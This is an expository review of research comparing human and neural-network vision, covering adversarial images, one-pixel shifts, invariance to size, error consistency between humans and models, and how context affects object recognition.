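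Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, questioned how much people and networks agreed. They objected to Zhou and Firestone's main measure, the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a participant who guesses will match the network once on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that method, 45% of participants would count as agreeing even if they all guessed. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of pictures on which people chose the network's label.

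| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight patterns like television static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
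| Altered digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs altered in one corner | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Three-dimensional objects with altered surfaces | 83% | 60% | 50% |

None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on as many as half of the pictures. Much of the agreement came from a few pictures that plainly resembled their labels, such as one labelled "chain-link fence". On 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was no better than chance.

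Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own:

- They gave people four labels for each of ten fooling images. With random alternatives, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. With alternatives that shared visible features with the picture, the figure was 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. An orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", for example, could also be a lighter, a missile or a table lamp.
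- They replaced the pictures with others that the network had given the same labels just as confidently. For the pictures that looked least like their labels, agreement fell below chance.
- They tried fooling images made for a network that reads handwritten digits. Agreement was at chance for those that looked like random noise and only slightly higher for those with regular patterns.
- They made new static-like images for networks trained on ImageNet and asked people which of three best matched a label. People did no better than chance, even on any single image.
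- They chose images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on the label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternatives looked plausible.

The researchers picked the plausible alternatives by eye, which made the test hard for people by design. The drop from 49.8% to 28.5% therefore shows how much agreement depends on the answer options, but it doesn't show that the true level of agreement is close to zero. The static-like images are stronger evidence of a difference between people and networks, because the test that used them didn't depend on handpicked labels. But all five experiments used fooling images, so they can't show whether a small change to a photograph of a dog could make a person call it something else.

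Dujmović and colleagues also mention a 2020 finding that is closer to the one-pixel attack. Malhotra and colleagues added one pixel to each CIFAR-10 training picture to identify its class. Networks trained on these pictures learned to classify by that pixel and ignored the rest. A network can evidently learn to treat a single pixel as decisive if that pixel identifies the class in the training pictures.

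### Small leanings without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness levels, affect people who have as much time as they want. In three experiments with nearly 400 online participants each, people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given object.

In one experiment, the attack pushed two versions of the same picture towards different labels. Both might show an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants were asked which version looked more like a cat, or which looked more like a truck. Their answers for the same pair differed depending on the question, so they were not just choosing the clearer picture.

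With changes of only two levels, participants chose the version that the attack had pushed towards the named object on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to design the changes chose it on 85.3%. The effect on people was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the change.

This is a leaning rather than a mistake, since people made relatively few errors when they had to label a single altered picture, even with changes of 16 levels. But the experiment does show that people pick up some of what misleads a network, even in changes that most would dismiss as noise. This influence shows when people must choose between nearly identical pictures, because they can no longer base their answer on the object itself.

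Changes designed with a vision transformer also influenced people more than those designed with a convolutional network. The transformer's changes tended to follow edges in the photograph, and people's choices correlated weakly with how strongly the changes did so. If people respond mainly to such structure, an isolated pixel should influence them even less than these results suggest.

### Attacking single neurons

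The effects in people could still be small because the attacks were poor. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, built a stronger attack on a monkey's brain. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, each picking up the activity of nearby neurons. They then trained a network to predict the responses, used it to design image changes that should alter those responses as much as possible, and showed the monkey the altered pictures. After each day's recording, they retrained the network on the results and designed better changes.

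The attack improved over six days, and for the smallest changes its effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second and last days. Random noise of the same size had much less effect. These results support the sceptics' main point that a brain can seem more robust than it is if the attacker knows little about it.

To compare neurons with network units, Guo and colleagues divided the largest change in each response by its normal variation across ordinary pictures. The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The neurons' true sensitivity may be higher than measured, because the researchers had full knowledge of the networks' filters but could attack the neurons only through an imperfect model.

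The neurons responded to changes with an L2 size of 1, which is smaller than turning one pixel from black to white (√3, or about 1.73). Spread evenly over a colour picture 224 pixels wide, a change of size 1 alters each value by about two thirds of a brightness level. In a separate test, 50 people tried to tell such pictures from the originals and were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a size of about 2.5, the attack could make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred class as to one from its favourite class.

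These sizes are similar to those of one-pixel changes, but the attack could spread its changes over the whole picture, so a single pixel might not have the same effect. The result also doesn't show that the monkey made a mistake, or even leaned toward one, because it never had to identify anything. Guo and colleagues describe the result as a paradox, since primate vision seems stable while its neurons are sensitive. Recognition may be less robust than it seems, or the brain may correct the errors of individual neurons, either by combining the responses of many neurons or at a later stage.

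### Changing what people report

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether people's recognition is less robust than it seems. They recruited 119 people online, showed them pictures for 200 milliseconds each, and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Some of the altered pictures were made with an ordinary ResNet50 and others with adversarially trained versions of it. The changes had an L2 size of up to 30, and random changes of that size do not affect what people report.

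Changes designed with the ordinary network hardly affected people. Changes of size 30 designed with the best adversarially trained network stopped people from reporting the original animal about 90% of the time. When Gaziv and colleagues designed changes to make people see a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% from guessing. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people stopped reporting the original animal.

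Here people actually gave the attacker's answer rather than just leaning towards it. This is the best evidence for the sceptical view, but the changes were much larger than those in the one-pixel attack. An L2 size of 30 is about 34 times the size of a typical one-pixel change and corresponds to about 20 brightness levels per value across the whole picture.

Whether people were wrong is also debatable. If a network adds enough cat-like features to a photograph of a dog, "cat" may be a reasonable description of it. Elsayed and colleagues faced the same difficulty and relied on people with unlimited time to confirm that their pictures still showed the original object. Gaziv and colleagues counted any departure from the original label as an error, whatever the altered picture looked like.

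In the monkey study, Guo and colleagues criticised earlier experiments for using changes with an L2 size above about 20, because an attacker could then simply paste in a small picture of the target. They put the changes that Elsayed and colleagues used at 48.7. The later study's size of 30 is also over this limit, although DiCarlo and Lee worked on both studies. However, blending in a real photograph of the target animal at the same size had no effect, and the network's changes began to shift people towards the target at a size of about 9. The attack was therefore more than a crude mixture of two pictures, but it is still unclear how often people would make a definite mistake after a change too small to alter what the picture shows.

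### What an equal test would need

In an equal test, people and networks would have the same exposure and the same answer options, and the attacker would have the same number of attempts against each. Gaziv and colleagues nearly met the last two conditions. They compared people with a second network of the same type as the one that designed the changes, but trained separately, so the attacker had no direct access to either. Both chose among the same nine animals. The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as the adversarially trained network. Even this comparison favours people, because the second network resembles the first much more closely than a person does.

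More recent studies have given people and models the same answer options in other settings. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models with six people on pictures covered by geometric masks. Both chose from the same ten labels, and the people had no time limit. The people were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty, so a short list of labels is not enough to make people fail. But the researchers chose this setting because it fooled some models especially often, and they did not search for masks that would fool people. *LAION-C* (2025) gave 19 people 16 labels and 2.5 seconds per picture, with a bonus for good performance, but its pictures had ordinary distortions and no adversarial changes.

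Better models of the brain could give attackers more of the access they lack. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) describes attacks on networks fitted to scans of human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. How these attacks would affect real brains is still unknown. The title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) suggests that a network with adversarial training may be an imperfect guide to human vision.

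Viewing time is the hardest condition to match, because no particular duration corresponds to one pass through a network. Showing a picture briefly and following it with visual noise limits eye movements and feedback in the brain, but it also makes unaltered pictures harder to recognise. An experimenter would need to test several viewing times and, at each one, compare people's accuracy on altered and unaltered pictures.

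The number of attempts is easier to equalise for a one-pixel attack if the network's search is short. An experimenter could make 100 one-pixel versions of each of 100 small pictures and collect 20 answers to each version, or 200,000 answers in total. This would take 2,000 people if each saw only one version of each picture, to avoid recognising it from an earlier trial. That is far fewer than the 14,000 in Ullman and colleagues' study of minimal images. The network would label the same 10,000 versions, using the same ten labels. The experimenter would then retest the most harmful versions on new participants, because with so many versions some would produce several wrong answers by chance.

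## Whether larger models and training sets remove the failures

Most of the networks that failed in these tests date from the 2010s and were trained on about a million photographs. Some researchers expect that larger models and much larger, more varied training sets will remove the failures without a new design. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) quote Suriya Gunasekar's 2022 suggestion that the size of very large datasets might itself make networks robust. Others argue that training can make an error rarer but can't rule it out, so they favor a different design, such as the alias-free network.

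Most of the evidence for more data comes from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, in which Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people in 85,120 trials on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. They ran the same tests on models that differed in training method, architecture and amount of data, from 1 million to 1 billion pictures, and the best models beat people on most of the sets. According to a summary of the study from Machine Learning for Science (2022), training on large datasets seemed much more effective than imitating biology. But the study compared existing models, many of which differed in several ways at once, and higher accuracy doesn't show that a model has stopped making the odd mistakes people never make.

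### Moving the camera by one pixel

Shifman and Weiss tested both remedies, more data and a new design, on one-pixel shifts. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a 224 by 224 square, and moved the square by one pixel. Moving it to the right removes the leftmost column of pixels and adds a new column on the right, as happens when a camera turns very slightly. The alias-free network's guarantee holds only for circular shifts, so it doesn't cover this change, even though only one column in 224 is new.

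They used two measures. Consistency is the probability that a random shift leaves the output unchanged. Adversarial robustness is the share of pictures on which no allowed shift changes the output. With a one-pixel limit, an attacker can choose from eight shifts, counting diagonals. If exactly one of them changes the output, the picture is seven-eighths consistent but not robust.

Shifman and Weiss applied each measure to the model's label and to its internal representation, a list of 512 to 2,048 numbers that other programs can use for tasks such as searching for similar pictures. To decide whether a shift had changed the representation in a way that mattered, they found the most similar picture to the original among about 1,300 others of the same class and checked whether the shifted version matched the same one.

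The table covers 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays fully in view. ResNet-50 and the large ConvNeXt are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. OpenCLIP was trained on 2 billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2 on a very large collection of unlabeled pictures.

| | Nearest match changed by the worst one-pixel shift | Label changed by the worst one-pixel shift | Label changed by a random one-pixel shift |
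|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54% | 14% | 5.5% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 34% | 6% | 2.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 43% | 15% | 5.6% |
| DINOv2 | 38% | 7% | 2.4% |
| Alias-free network | 10% | 3% | 1.0% |

DINOv2 changed its label about half as often as ResNet-50, so newer models have improved, but an attacker could still change the label of about 7% of pictures by moving the camera one pixel, and 16% with shifts of up to nine pixels. The alias-free network did best in every column, although it was trained only on ImageNet. It kept most of its advantage when the shifts were realistic rather than circular.

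The results for the nearest match are less serious than they look. All the candidates belong to the same class, so when the match for a golf ball changes, the new match is another golf ball. If two candidates are almost equally similar to the picture, a tiny change in the representation is enough to swap them. In one of Shifman and Weiss's examples, DINOv2 switched among only four matches for 1,024 crops of a photograph of a baby with a lens cap. The 38% figure shows that the representation changed enough to swap close candidates, but not that it changed much. Measuring the size of the change would require comparing how far the representation moved with the usual distance between two pictures.

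In another example, however, the probability that DINOv2 gave to "golf ball" changed drastically as the crop moved sideways by a few pixels. In similar examples the probability rose and fell in waves, which Shifman and Weiss attribute to the patches in a vision transformer. Cutting the picture into patches is in effect subsampling with a very large stride. The patches don't overlap, so a one-pixel sideways shift pushes a column of pixels across every vertical boundary between them and alters the contents of every patch.

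It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from data. The large ConvNeXt did slightly better than DINOv2 without a huge training set, though the difference could be chance in a sample of 1,000. OpenCLIP changed its label about as often as ResNet-50, which was trained on roughly a thousandth as many pictures. OpenCLIP was also less accurate in this test, at 69% against 77%, and a less accurate model tends to have more pictures close to the border between two labels. But a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet changed its nearest match for 63% of the pictures, far more than DINOv2. Model size seems to help too. A small ConvNeXt trained on the same photographs as the large one changed its label for 10% of the pictures under the worst shift, compared with 6% for the large one. Only this last comparison keeps the training set fixed, and none of them varies the amount of data alone.

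### Choosing the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy called Robust Inference by Crop Selection, which needs no further training. A program scores every possible smaller crop of the picture using only the pixels inside that crop, then passes only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier.

Suppose a camera captures a strip of a scene with six possible crops, which score 12, 40, 25, 71, 33 and 18 from left to right. The program picks the fourth because it has the highest score. If the camera moves one pixel to the right, the first crop drops out and a new one enters with a score of 55. The crop that scored 71 contains the same pixels as before, so the program picks it again and the classifier gets an identical input. The method fails only if that crop leaves the frame or a new crop has a higher score.

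This leads to a simple bound. A picture n pixels wide has n − k + 1 positions for a crop k pixels wide. Shifts of up to Δ pixels in either direction bring n − k + 1 + 2Δ positions into view altogether, and n − k + 1 − 2Δ of these stay in view throughout. If the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere, the same one wins after every allowed shift with a probability of at least

((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

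The fraction is squared because the crop must stay in view both horizontally and vertically. In the main experiments, n was 224 and k was 140, so for one-pixel shifts the bound is (83/87)², or 91%. Actual robustness can be higher because a good classifier often gives the same answer for two different crops.

The score can reduce these failures without locating the object. One version multiplied the pixels by a fixed set of random numbers and kept the remainder after a division, which can't locate an object but always gives the same result for the same pixels. With this score, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's nearest match for 5% of the pictures instead of 38%, and its label for 1.3% instead of 7%. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%, a small loss considering that the classifier received only 39% of the picture's area.

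The guarantee gets weaker as the shifts get larger, and for nine pixels the bound is only 42%. Unlike the alias-free network, the method handles only whole-pixel shifts. It also doesn't protect against the one-pixel attack, because the altered pixel may lie inside the chosen crop. Changing that pixel also changes the scores, so an attacker could influence which crop the classifier sees.

### Unfamiliar characters at new sizes

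Han and colleagues found that people recognise new letters at new sizes. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, gave a similar test to six vision-language models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw two pictures of characters, one at full size and the other shrunk to between a tenth and nine tenths of that size, and had to say whether they showed the same character regardless of size. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

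The models were 98.8 to 100% accurate with printed English letters and 95 to 98% accurate with handwritten ones. Qiu and colleagues also used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts, and accuracy there was only 74 to 83%.

The models' results on familiar letters fit example-based invariance, since their training pictures from the internet would have included English letters at every size. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, recognised 71% of matching pairs of Greek letters at different sizes but only 4% of matching pairs in Braille. Qiu and colleagues tested whether the harder scripts were simply more intricate, but found only a weak relation between intricacy and this model's accuracy.

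Another possibility is that the models can't match Omniglot characters even when the size stays the same. Qiu and colleagues tested this with pairs of identical pictures.

| Omniglot characters | Matching pairs recognised, same size | Matching pairs recognised, different sizes | Non-matching pairs recognised, different sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 66% | 93% |
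| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99% | 59% | 95% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 55% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 99% | 81% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63% | 62% | 93% |

Five of the models recognised almost every identical pair, so poor matching at the same size doesn't explain their failures. The exception is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which missed about as many pairs at the same size as at different sizes. Its Braille result is therefore poor evidence about size. However, a model could match two identical pictures by detecting that the inputs are the same, without representing the character's shape. Two different drawings of one character at the same size would have made a better comparison, because they would show how well the models match unfamiliar shapes when size doesn't vary.

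The models may also have used names as a shortcut. A model that reads both pictures as "R" can compare the names and ignore the shapes, but not if it has no name for the character. Gemini's written reasoning in a related test suggests this. When Qiu and colleagues asked whether one picture was a rotated copy of the other, it named a familiar "C" before considering the rotation, but examined the strokes of an unfamiliar Gujarati character. The people in Han and colleagues' experiment couldn't name the Korean letters, but still matched them well across a tenfold change in size. The two tests used different characters and procedures, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Qiu and colleagues tested people only on rotation, where nine participants got every pair right, including pairs from unfamiliar scripts.

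It is also unclear whether the failures come from the vision encoder or the language model. Qiu and colleagues trained the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,729 sketches, leaving the vision encoder unchanged. The sketches had plain descriptions, such as "a sketch of a dog", that didn't mention size or rotation. On new sketches, the complete system then recognised 94% of matching pairs at different sizes, up from 87%, and 82% of rotated pairs, up from 13%. The encoder must already have represented much of the necessary information, which the language model had not been using. Qiu and colleagues did not repeat this test with Omniglot characters. The poor Omniglot results therefore show that the complete systems lack intrinsic invariance to size, but their vision encoders may be more invariant than the systems as a whole.

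Increasing the size of the language model seems to have made little difference to accuracy on Omniglot characters at different sizes. Accuracy fell from 77% to 74% between the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and rose from 76% to 77% between the 8-billion and 30-billion versions of Qwen3-VL. The two commercial models did best, at 80% and 83%, but their sizes and training data are not public.

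### Whether equal accuracy means equal errors

Two systems can both label 80% of pictures correctly and fail on entirely different ones. In their 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

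Suppose a person and a network each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, an expected agreement of 0.68. If they are both wrong on 10 pictures instead, they are both right on 70, and the observed agreement is 0.80. The error consistency is then (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. It would be 0 if their errors were unrelated and 1 if they failed on exactly the same pictures.

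That example happens to be close to the level at which people agree with each other. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 0.39 between two people on the same kind of test, so even people share only part of their errors. Geirhos and colleagues found that models, including those more accurate than people, agreed with people considerably less than people agreed with each other. In many cases, agreement improved when the training set was 10 to 1,000 times larger. An undated summary of the work from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems still describes the gap as high despite the progress of large general-purpose models.

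These averages combine easy and nearly impossible pictures. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 data by how hard each distortion was for people. A contrast setting and a blur setting have no common scale, so they used the drop in people's accuracy as the scale. They first converted each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1, and then calculated

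difficulty score = (average for distorted pictures − average for undistorted pictures) / spread for undistorted pictures.

For example, if people are 95% accurate on undistorted pictures and 70% on blurred ones, the converted values are 2.94 and 0.85. Dividing the change, −2.09, by a spread of 0.5 gives a score of −4.2. Any other distortion with that score counts as equally hard, however different it looks.

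A clustering method sorted the 65 distortion settings into four groups: about as easy as undistorted pictures, moderately hard, very hard, and so hard that people could only guess. Xu and colleagues left out the last group because guesses don't show how an observer sees. For the moderately hard and very hard groups, they combined error consistency with how often two observers choose the same label when both are wrong. They divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other.

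Which models resembled people most depended on the difficulty:

- On moderately hard pictures, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, although the transformers were typically more accurate on undistorted pictures.
- On very hard pictures, the order was reversed. The error consistency of convolutional networks fell almost to zero under heavy blur and heavy noise.
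- Models trained on pictures with text, such as CLIP and BLIP, did well in both groups.

No model came close to the agreement between people. The ranking of the model families is less certain than this gap, because the models also differed in training data, each distortion setting had only four participants, and Xu and colleagues list EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the transformers. But the reversal shows that a single average over all the distortions can hide large differences between models.

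Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) studied these wrong answers in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, using the 12 distortions and 16 categories from Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 experiments. They looked for lopsided confusions between pairs of categories. If a network calls 6% of dogs "cat" but 2% of cats "dog", the difference for that pair is 4 percentage points. They counted how many of the 120 possible pairs had any difference and calculated the average difference in those pairs.

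| | Pairs with a lopsided confusion | Average difference in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.2% | 4.2 points |
| All networks together | 53.5% | 14.1 points |
| Networks trained on one distortion | 50.3% | 3.0 points |
| Networks trained on a mixture of noise | 58.3% | 2.5 points |

People made slightly lopsided errors across many pairs of categories, whereas networks made strongly lopsided errors in fewer pairs. An extreme example is ResNet-152 labelling noisy pictures "bottle", which Geirhos and colleagues had seen. Caglar and colleagues found that the label networks wrongly gave most often changed from one distortion to another, more than it did for people.

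The three standard networks did not differ significantly from people in average accuracy, but their errors were significantly more lopsided. Training on distorted pictures made two groups of networks more accurate than people and reduced how lopsided their errors were to below the human level. Their errors still involved fewer pairs of categories than people's did, so the training didn't reproduce the human pattern. Caglar and colleagues found the same contrast between people and 15 newer models, including those ranked most human-like on error consistency.

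The evidence is stronger for the size of the differences than for the number of lopsided pairs. The count includes even tiny differences, so it rises as errors accumulate. Combining several people's answers can also make their errors look more widely spread than any one person's. When Caglar and colleagues analysed participants individually, they found fewer lopsided pairs, which they attribute to the smaller number of trials. But each participant's average difference was between 2.4 and 4.3 points, far below the 12.1 to 15.4 points of the standard networks and one group of networks trained on distorted pictures.

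### Changing what the network learns to do

Besides adding data or changing the architecture, researchers can change the training task. In discriminative training, an ordinary classifier learns only which label is most probable for a given picture. In generative training, a network learns how probable the picture itself is, so it has to capture what real pictures look like. Models trained in these two ways usually also differ in size and data. To isolate the effect of the task, Chang Ortega and colleagues used one architecture and one training set in each test and varied only the balance between the two tasks.

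A classifier's scores contain information that softmax throws away. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "dog", "cat" and "ship" give the same probabilities as scores of 5, 4 and 3, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But the sum of e raised to each score is about 11 in the first case and 223 in the second. This sum can be used to represent how probable the picture is, so the second picture would be rated about 20 times as probable as the first. Training then adjusts the differences between scores to get the label right, and their overall level to distinguish real pictures from artificial ones.

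Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 versions, from purely discriminative to purely generative, and compared them with people on six tests. These included judging which of two distorted pictures is closer to an original, judging how glossy a surface looks, and choosing between shape and texture when the two conflict. On every test, a mixture matched people best. The best generative share was about 50 to 60% on most tests, but 30% for using the same parts of a picture as people do and 80% for being unsure about the same pictures.

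The purely generative version had not learned to assign labels, so it unsurprisingly never won the tests that depend on them. Compared with purely discriminative training, mixed training improved error consistency with people on distorted pictures and raised shape bias to nearly 0.7, well above that of ResNet-50. The architecture and training set stayed the same, so these gains came from the training task and not from more data. However, large image generators such as Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which had learned from far more pictures and from text, still had higher error consistency. Mixed training and larger scale may therefore be complementary, but Chang Ortega and colleagues did not test mixed training at that scale, where it would be very expensive.

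Blurring the pictures given to an ordinary discriminative model is a much simpler change, and it could partly reproduce the human-like behaviour of generative models, according to a 2026 study by Max Wolff and others that Chang Ortega and colleagues cite. Some of the apparent benefit of generative training may therefore come from relying less on fine detail, which is also what a one-pixel change alters.

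## Whether an object's surroundings decide what it is seen as

An object's context is everything in the picture outside the object, and it can mislead a network even when the object is unchanged. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the example of a commercial labelling service that recognised cows on an Alpine pasture but found no animal in a picture of a cow on a beach.

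A person would recognise the cow in both places, but experiments show that people don't ignore the surroundings. There is better evidence that people can override the context when they see the object clearly, though even clear objects are harder to recognise in the wrong surroundings.

### How context affects people

In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) had 96 students read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", and then see a drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds. A dot then marked one position, and the students said whether the named object had been there. In some drawings the object floated in the air, was the wrong size, or stood in an unlikely place, such as a hydrant in a kitchen or on top of a mailbox.

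The students missed 24.9% of normally placed objects and 45.0% of those that broke an expectation. They also wrongly said "yes" slightly more often, so they weren't just answering "no" whenever something looked odd. The effect held for large objects and for objects at the centre of gaze. Wrong size hurt performance more than any other single change. People in Han and colleagues' experiment recognised new letters across a tenfold change in size, but those letters appeared alone, so nothing made their size look wrong.

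Context can also help. In *Spatial context in recognition*, Bar and Ullman (1996) found that people recognised objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects in a scene were in their proper positions relative to one another. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Mengmi Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) measured how this benefit depends on an object's size. They marked one object in a photograph with a box, showed the photograph for 200 milliseconds, and asked people to type what the object was. When people saw only the contents of the box, they named 14% of the smallest objects (about 1 degree across) and 67% of the largest (about 8 degrees). Showing the whole photograph multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and by 1.1 for the largest.

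In photographs 1,280 pixels wide, blurring an object's surroundings with a spread of up to 8 pixels made no measurable difference, but at 32 pixels the benefit of context disappeared. For medium-sized objects, blurring the object reduced accuracy more than blurring its surroundings by the same amount. The layout of the scene also mattered, since shuffling the photograph in 16 or 64 pieces reduced accuracy, although shuffling it in four large pieces did not. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the surroundings with a texture that had similar fine detail but no recognisable content, the context stopped helping.

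In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested people and networks on the same pictures. They used a 3D simulator to make household scenes in which an object floated a quarter of a metre above its support, stood in an unlikely place, or was two to four times its normal size. Each change made people less accurate, even enlargement, which should have made the object easier to see. People did much worse on a small object that floated in an unlikely place than on one whose surroundings were replaced with plain grey.

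They also used photographs in which an object from one picture had been pasted into another. The table shows how often people correctly named the object after seeing the picture for 200 milliseconds.

| Size of object | In its own photograph | Without surroundings | Pasted into a fitting scene | Pasted into an unfitting scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 degree | 56.0% | 10.1% | 18.8% | 5.9% |
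| 1.75 to 2.25 degrees | 66.8% | 38.9% | 48.6% | 22.3% |
| 3.5 to 4.5 degrees | 78.9% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 38.8% |
| 7 to 9 degrees | 88.7% | 77.4% | 70.7% | 59.0% |

Pasting by itself lowers accuracy somewhat, because it creates unnatural edges and sizes, so the fairest comparison is between the last two columns. Accuracy in an unfitting scene was 31% of accuracy in a fitting one for the smallest objects, and 83% for the largest. Context therefore influences people less when the object is large and clear, but it still has some influence, at least in a brief glance.

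These experiments didn't test how well people name misplaced objects without a time limit. People would probably do much better, because they quickly notice that something is wrong and then look longer. When Biederman and colleagues told students in advance which object to judge and where it would be, the students detected 88% of the violations after a single 150-millisecond view. They also cite a study in which people's first look at an unlikely object lasted 650 milliseconds, compared with 300 for a likely one. They think people spent most of the extra time looking at an object they had already recognised, because an unlikely object is interesting.

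### Weighing the object against the background

Suppose a system has to choose between "cow" and "seal", and it estimates the probability of "cow" once from the animal alone and once from the background alone. The background estimate is 98% for a pasture and 2% for a beach. The animal estimate is 60% for a distant, blurred cow and 95% for a close, clear one. These numbers are invented.

With fixed weights, the system always gives the two estimates equal weight. For the close cow on the beach, the probability of "cow" is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 2% = 48.5%, so the answer is "seal". With varying weights, the object counts for 20% when it is blurred and 90% when it is clear. The close cow is clear, so the probability of "cow" is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 2% = 85.7%, and the answer is "cow".

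| Picture | Probability of "cow", fixed weights | Probability of "cow", varying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Distant cow on a pasture | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Distant cow on a beach | 31.0% | 13.6% |
| Close cow on a pasture | 96.5% | 95.3% |
| Close cow on a beach | 48.5% | 85.7% |

Discounting context means reducing the background's weight when the object is clear. If the weight varies this way, the system relies on the background more than before when the cow is distant, which helps on the pasture and hurts on the beach. In the human results, too, context helps most and misleads most when objects are small.

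Bomatter and colleagues built a network called CRTNet that works in a similar way. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and its context together, and then calculates

final prediction = p × (object alone) + (1 − p) × (object and context),

where p is the network's estimate of how reliable the first prediction is. For the largest objects, its accuracy in an unfitting scene was 76% of its accuracy in a fitting one, fairly close to the 83% for people. An earlier network from the same laboratory, which always combined object and context, kept only 60%, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

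Across the simulated scenes, the correlation between CRTNet's accuracy and people's was 0.89. But a version that used only the prediction from the object had the same correlation, so this figure is not evidence that CRTNet uses context as people do.

Ordinary networks add up scores instead of averaging probabilities, so a clear object can override its surroundings without any change in the weights. If the animal's own pixels put "cow" 6.9 points ahead of "seal" and the beach takes away 3.9, "cow" is still about 20 times as probable. But if cows never appear on beaches in the training pictures, training does little to limit the beach's effect. If the beach takes away 10 points instead, the network answers "seal", even though the cow is clearly visible.

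### Familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds

Beery and colleagues tested how much a network depends on familiar places, using 57,868 photographs of wild animals from 20 automatic cameras in the American Southwest. Each camera stayed in one place, so its background hardly changed. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites.

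| Share of animals the network got wrong | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19% | 41% |
| Photograph cropped to the animal | 8% | 20% |

Cropping halved the errors at both kinds of site, but it also made the animal larger in the network's input, so removing background may not explain the whole improvement. Even with cropping, the network made more than twice as many errors at new sites as at familiar ones. A crop still contains a little background, and the sites also differed in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. Researchers still use these photographs to test recognition in new places, as in *WildIng* (2026).

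Models trained on far more pictures also associate objects with backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that railway tracks often led CLIP to label a picture "locomotive" or "bullet train" when it showed some unrelated object. This finding comes from inspecting CLIP's labels, not from a controlled test, but one would expect a model trained on pictures from the internet to associate tracks with trains.

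*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) helps explain how such errors can arise. It found that models such as CLIP represent a picture as nearly the sum of one part for the object and another for the background. A label's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in this representation, so the background contributes to the score, much as the beach did in the example.

The same study trained a model on artificial pictures to produce representations that don't depend on the background. It then tested the model on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of water birds and land birds against water or land. In the hardest version, every training picture showed a bird against its usual background, but the model was still more than 90% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background. It evidently had enough information about the bird, and the problem was how much weight the background was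 given.

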